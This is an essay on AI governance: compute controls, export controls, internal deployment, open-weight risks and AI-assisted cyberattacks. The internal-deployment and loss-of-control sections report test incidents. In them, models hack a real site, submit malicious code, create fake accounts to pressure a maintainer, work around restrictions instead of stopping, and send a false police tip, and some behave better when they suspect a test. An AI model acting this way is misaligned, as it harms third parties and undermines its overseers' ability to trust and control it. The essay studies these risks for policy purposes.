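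$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.3 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

That is about 94 million hours of computing on a single chip. A thousand chips would take almost eleven years, and 50,000 would take about eleven weeks. A developer who wants to finish quickly therefore needs a building full of chips, with a power supply that is hard to hide.

The comparison between AI and uranium rests on how each is produced. Miners and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or weapons material, and chip factories and data centres turn silicon into AI models. In each case, one expensive step serves both good and bad purposes, and officials can monitor it. For AI, they could keep a register of advanced chips or require cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of them.

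In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would limit chip production and track who buys the chips, and the hardware would block training runs above a set size. They accept that some of the hardware is not ready and that governments have not shown the will to use it.

"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, is modeled on the bargain of Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely and deny chips to countries that stay out. Critics expect a club of rich countries to widen the divide between members and everyone else, an old complaint about the nuclear treaty as well.

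### Where the comparison fails

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot by weighing and measuring material, but inspectors who have counted a company's chips still need to know what the chips have been computing, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Sastry and colleagues think governments would probably find such monitoring too intrusive with current techniques. Biological inspections have a similar problem.

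Chips also have far more uses than enriched uranium. A hospital group and a weapons programme could rent the same chips. Controls can target data-centre AI chips without affecting ordinary computing, since these made up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. But among the companies and universities that need AI chips, a shortage burdens harmless users as well as dangerous ones.

Training produces a file of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone who obtains it can run the model with far less hardware than the developer needed to train it. Someone who steals the weights skips training, the step that chip controls restrict, whereas a government that steals a bomb design still needs uranium. Chip controls therefore depend on good security at the companies that train the models, and on what those companies choose to publish.

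Chips do not give off radiation, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material, which makes chips easier to smuggle.

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia, which designs most of them, offered Chinese customers versions that fell just under the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. It has since relaxed them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department began to judge such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

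Nuclear suppliers agreed to sell less freely after India's 1974 nuclear test. The chip supplier, by contrast, weakened its controls for commercial and political reasons while it still had a large lead, so a chokepoint is useful only while those who hold it are willing to restrict sales.

Buyers can get around the controls by smuggling chips, combining larger numbers of permitted ones, or renting compute in another country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In practice these chips are divided among many buyers, but if all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could finish a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in four weeks.

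In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. Either prosecutors catch only a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high, and the public evidence does not show which.

Smuggling on this scale would be disastrous with highly enriched uranium, since a bomb needs only tens of kilograms. Chip controls can tolerate more smuggling and still slow a rival down, because a rival trying to match the leading developers needs a great many chips and must replace them every few years as faster ones appear. The controls are much less suited to keeping a dangerous ability away from everyone.

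In the longer run, denying chips to a large country gives it a reason to make its own. Sastry and colleagues think building a separate supply chain would be extremely hard, but if China managed it, the United States would lose the chokepoint and most of the information it can now get from that chokepoint.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Rules about compute usually need a threshold, a number of operations above which a training run needs a report or a licence. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year. To keep catching models with that ability, a threshold that starts at $T_0$ must fall after $t$ years to:

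$$\frac{T_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer one estimate of $g$. They trained small models with combinations of the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, which makes $g$ about 1.9 a year. A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would then have to drop to about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ after three years. The estimate is rough because their largest runs were ten million times smaller than that $10^{26}$ threshold.

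Recent progress at the largest companies may be less steady. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year.

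The consequences for thresholds depend on the cause, which a chart of loss against release dates cannot show. If OpenAI used much more compute, a fixed compute threshold would still catch the new models. If it found better methods, other developers could soon reach the same ability while staying under the threshold. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects a bit of both. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once, along with larger training runs.

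That would make the jump a one-off, which somewhat eases worries about runaway progress but helps regulators less. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, but either a lasting acceleration or a sudden catch-up could make a threshold badly wrong between reviews.

How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. The compute needed for any particular ability falls over time, but the compute needed to build the most capable model has kept rising. Regulators who want to monitor the leading developers can therefore raise the threshold over time and still cover a handful of companies. If they want to stop anyone from getting a particular ability, they have to keep lowering the threshold, which then covers more people who mean no harm each year. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute controls may affect when people get an ability more than whether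 they do, and that society should use the delay to prepare.

A single threshold also misses small, specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Biden's order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss instead. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In reply, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wants shared measures, but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn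 to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could respect a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

A model's loss, or prediction error, indicates its abilities better than compute does. But outsiders can estimate compute from chips and electricity, whereas to learn the loss they would have to trust the company's figures or get access to its models. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a sensible compromise of keeping compute as the trigger and using broad tests of ability to decide when to lower the threshold. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

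### Models in use before release

Companies use their models in tests and in their own research before customers get them, but many downstream proposals treat deployment as starting with customer release. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that risks could be more severe inside a company than outside, because a model there may be able to access private code and even its own weights.

In July 2026, AI models attacked real targets during testing. OpenAI's models hacked the site Hugging Face, and the company later reported that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It found no resulting harm,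 but when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026).

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

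The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. They were bothered that two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to give warning of large ones, and these incidents partly support this view, since the failures were small and did come to light. But a warning that came two months late would be little help against a faster or more capable system.

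Anthropic's response resembles the physical containment of the 1970s, and it has the same limits. Cutting off a model's internet access makes testing safer but less realistic, and a model that helps with a company's research needs access to at least some of the company's code.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

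Anthropic is right about that, and it shows a weakness in rules that begin at release. A company can avoid them by never releasing a model and instead using it internally to make discoveries or build the next one. Stricter release rules make this more attractive. Regulators who want to know about the most capable systems need some right to inspect companies before they release a product.

### Who can stop an unreleased model

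In the United States, officials have mostly stopped models informally. According to Leicht, the administration kept Anthropic from widening access to one restricted programme, asked OpenAI to delay a series of models, and temporarily took Claude Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls on it. VandeHei reports that officials have rejected or pulled back several models without publicising it.

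Leicht thinks this power could last, which would make AI different from encryption. He argues that leading AI companies depend on enormous data centres, the government's goodwill and investors who are nervous, so they will accept a good deal of control to stay in business. This is plausible for the largest American companies. He worries most that intelligence agencies will end up making the decisions, and that neither Congress nor independent researchers will be able to check them. The panel that reviewed gain-of-function projects in private after 2017 had the same defect, and suspicion of it grew.

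The most formal commitments so far come from the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls, which the auditors should check against, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

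Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how early the government would intervene.

| Proposal | What is distinctive about it | Where it mainly acts |
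|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Once there is a model to evaluate |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | At release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | During training and internal use, and after harm |

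Leicht favoured an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would give independent evaluators a role, which would keep some expertise outside the intelligence agencies. Schiff's bill would give the government a firmer veto, but companies would need approval only for release, so the bill would rely largely on its other powers to address the problem of internal use.

The SAFE AI Act fits the evidence on internal use best. Evaluators inside a company could see a model before customers do, and liability for unintended actions would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face even if the model was not on sale. The act's limits on capability growth resemble the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed, and would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily game. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028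 if it became law in January 2027.

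## AI after release: open weights, misuse and defence

Whether it is safe to wait until a model is in public use before acting depends on what kind of harm it does. CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly and measurably, and the damage began to heal after factories stopped making them. In the mid-1980s, each year of delay let the amount of CFC-12 in the air grow by about 4%. An escaped pathogen would spread by itself, perhaps before anyone knew it existed. If cases doubled every four days, a month's delay would make the outbreak about 180 times bigger.

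AI can do harm of both kinds. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Harm | Speed | Visibility | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Minutes to days for each victim | Good, because banks and victims count losses | Usually, if someone refunds the money |
| Psychological harm to users | Weeks to years | Poor, because distress has many causes | Sometimes, but not after a suicide |
| Cyberattack | Minutes to days | Good if systems stop working, poor if someone quietly copies data | Systems yes, stolen secrets no |
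| Biological misuse | Days to weeks after the first infections | Poor until people fall ill | No, and it may keep spreading |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Unknown | Poor if the system hides what it is doing | Unknown |

Faked audio and video can cause both reversible and irreversible harm. A bank can refund a customer who was defrauded by a faked voice on the telephone, but LawAI points out that voters misled by a faked video on the eve of an election cannot "un-vote".

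### Slow harms and the courts

The resilience argument, that society should focus more on strengthening its defences than on restricting the technology, is strongest for fraud. Cases are frequent and mostly small, so banks and email companies can see which defences work and adjust them. If AI were helping criminals outpace those defences, losses would rise as a share of all payments even while banks spent more on prevention. That would be expensive, but defenders would have time to respond.

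Psychological harm is also slow, but much harder to measure. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

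A family that sues over a death has to show that the chatbot helped cause it. LawAI explains that this is difficult because many things affect a person's mental health, enthusiasm can look like addiction, and often only the company has the data on how people used the product. The states' central allegation may be easier to prove, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public. A state can also act for people whose losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

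The suits are too recent to show whether liability will make chatbots safer, and a large settlement would not show it either. Better evidence would come from independent testers who posed as vulnerable users before and after the suits and compared the chatbots' replies.

Liability works best when the company that loses in court still controls the product. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user at once, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

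### Why open release is a one-way step

When someone uses ChatGPT, the model runs on OpenAI's computers. The weights never leave the company, so it can watch for misuse, add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that the developer's options for controlling use "are lost permanently" after such a release. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

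US officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after long negotiations over its *classifiers*, filters that help the model refuse dangerous requests. Leicht argues that this approach will never work for open models, because users can remove the filters. The US government also took Fable 5 off the market for a time, as described earlier. No government could do that to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, because copies are already on private computers.

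Customers of company-run models find ways round the filters, and rivals can train their own models on the answers. A company can respond to both, but if someone steals the weights, the company has little more control over their use than if it had published them.

Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and safety researchers can study its inner workings. Hugging Face used one, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into the site, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face employs many AI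 engineers, so its success is weak evidence that hospitals could defend themselves the same way.

### A head start of about six months

Defenders can use the best company-run models to find weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older.

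The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got similar results for GLM-5.2, which it found comparable to a four-month-old model on hacking and a six-month-old one overall. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

It isn't clear that the gap between open-weight and leading closed models is closing. *Open-weight models*, a list of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the overall gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The tests differ, so half a year is a reasonable working figure for hacking but not for other capabilities.

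Attackers also save money by using open models. In AISI's simulated attack, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Anthropic's models.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, to give them a head start. It was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. The same Anthropic researchers found that it could also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques usually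 got past its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress these findings. By Lee and Barry's measure, GLM-5.3 matched the best company-run models of early 2026, so it had probably not fully caught up with Mythos Preview.

The gap overstates the time that defenders really have. Let $G$ be the gap, $A$ the wait before defenders can use the new model, $F$ the time they need to find and fix a flaw, and $I$ the time users take to install the fix. The time to spare is:

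$$G - A - F - I$$

Suppose the gap is six months, defenders get access after one month, and finding and fixing a flaw takes two. A browser that updates itself within two weeks has two and a half months to spare. A hospital that takes five months to install updates is exposed for two months.

Even this is optimistic, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 cheaply and reliably built exploits from published Firefox fixes before users received the fixes. For flaws like these, installing updates quickly matters more than how far behind the open models are.

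If companies kept their best models entirely to themselves, open models would fall further behind the true frontier, but defenders would gain no extra time, because they benefit only from models they can use.

### Attacks that good practice would stop

For much of 2026, defenders seemed to be ahead of attackers. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared, a sign that AI was finding many flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. When that article appeared on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

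Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If the rise began then, officials took about two months to report it. Attackers were combining software that security testers had designed to check their clients' systems with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the most prominent of these tools is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

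The NCSC found nothing new about the weaknesses and concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easier to detect. This is good evidence for the resilience argument, since the same precautions work whichever model the attacker uses. But the agency mostly learns about attacks that someone noticed, so its evidence may be missing quiet ones. It also warned that future tools might be stealthier.

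Many organisations have neglected those precautions for decades, and AI makes neglect more dangerous. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI system, given only rudimentary instructions by the attacker, found and exploited a way in within 90 minutes. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the undergrowth. The internet as a whole may benefit in this way, but that does not help a hospital that has to close its emergency department.

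Defenders can't simply hand their work to AI, as the NCSC's David Chismon explains in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI system gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in worked, and can try again if it didn't. Defensive work rarely gives such clear feedback, and a mistake can shut down the system the defender is protecting, so someone has to weigh each risky change and answer for it. American policymakers were already worried in November about outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to install fixes.

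Defenders could avoid some of this race by writing software without certain flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). A proof can cover every input within stated limits, whereas testing tries only some inputs. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years.

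A better hacking model cannot break a correct proof, so this kind of defence should last, but it covers only what the proof states. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay below a set size. That proof would not help an organisation that left a password on a public website, and many of the attacks the NCSC describes depend on mistakes like that.

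According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The agency advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open models reach a similar ability about half a year later, attackers could have it by mid-2027, and protecting against known weaknesses would no longer be enough.

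To judge whether defenders are keeping up, officials need to know how long organisations take to install a fix and how soon attackers exploit the flaw. The number of flaws that developers fix is much less informative, because it rises both when software gets safer and when AI uncovers more flaws than anyone expected. It would be a bad sign if a growing share of successful attacks used previously unknown flaws, because good security practice protects least against those.

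### Different safeguards for different users

A company that runs its own model can give some customers more freedom than others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

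*Tiered access* of this kind improves the Misuse-Use Tradeoff described earlier by reducing $f$, the share of legitimate uses that a restriction blocks. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of misuses and 20% of legitimate uses, and approved specialists account for three-quarters of the legitimate uses it blocks. Exempting these specialists cuts $f$ from 20% to 5%, which quadruples the ratio of harm prevented to good lost. The improvement disappears if attackers can get approval too.

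Users' promises alone are a weak safeguard, as the virologist Andrew Lewis found when he shared hazardous viruses in the 1970s. Anthropic is in a stronger position than Lewis was because it can monitor approved customers and end their access. But the organisations that most need help, such as small hospitals, are probably the least likely to apply. Limiting access to approved customers also loses much of its value when someone releases an open model with the same abilities, so it mainly gives defenders a head start.

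### Biological misuse and loss of control

Defenders cannot get a fix for biological misuse to everyone overnight. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived far faster than earlier vaccines had, but they still took about eleven months to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An engineered pathogen could spread around the world in much less time.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models. This measures how often a model refuses, but does not show that its answers would enable anyone to make a weapon. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA could stop some attackers, so the resilience argument still has some force. But if those checks fail, the remaining defences are slow, and any deaths are irreversible.

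Researchers and officials should test the defences before an attack does. Researchers can compare how well beginners do at harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI, and officials can place trial orders with DNA suppliers to see whether they catch dangerous requests. If AI helped beginners a great deal and suppliers kept missing dangerous orders, that would be a strong reason not to publish the weights of models that can give such help. Leicht suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones, so that developers could remove the dangerous ones and users could not easily train them back in. If that worked, developers could keep many of the benefits of open release.

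The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from small incidents. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests. Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so ordinary security would have stopped many of them. The companies were running the models themselves, so they could shut them down. If an open model escaped its owner's control, someone would have to find and stop each copy.

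These incidents would be reassuring if companies' own monitoring caught them quickly and later models caused fewer. A serious failure that monitoring had missed would be strong evidence against relying on resilience. A fall in the number of incidents would be harder to interpret than a fall in fraud, because a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test. When AISI replayed its July test of Claude Mythos 5, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also included more frequent comments that the situation seemed to be a test.
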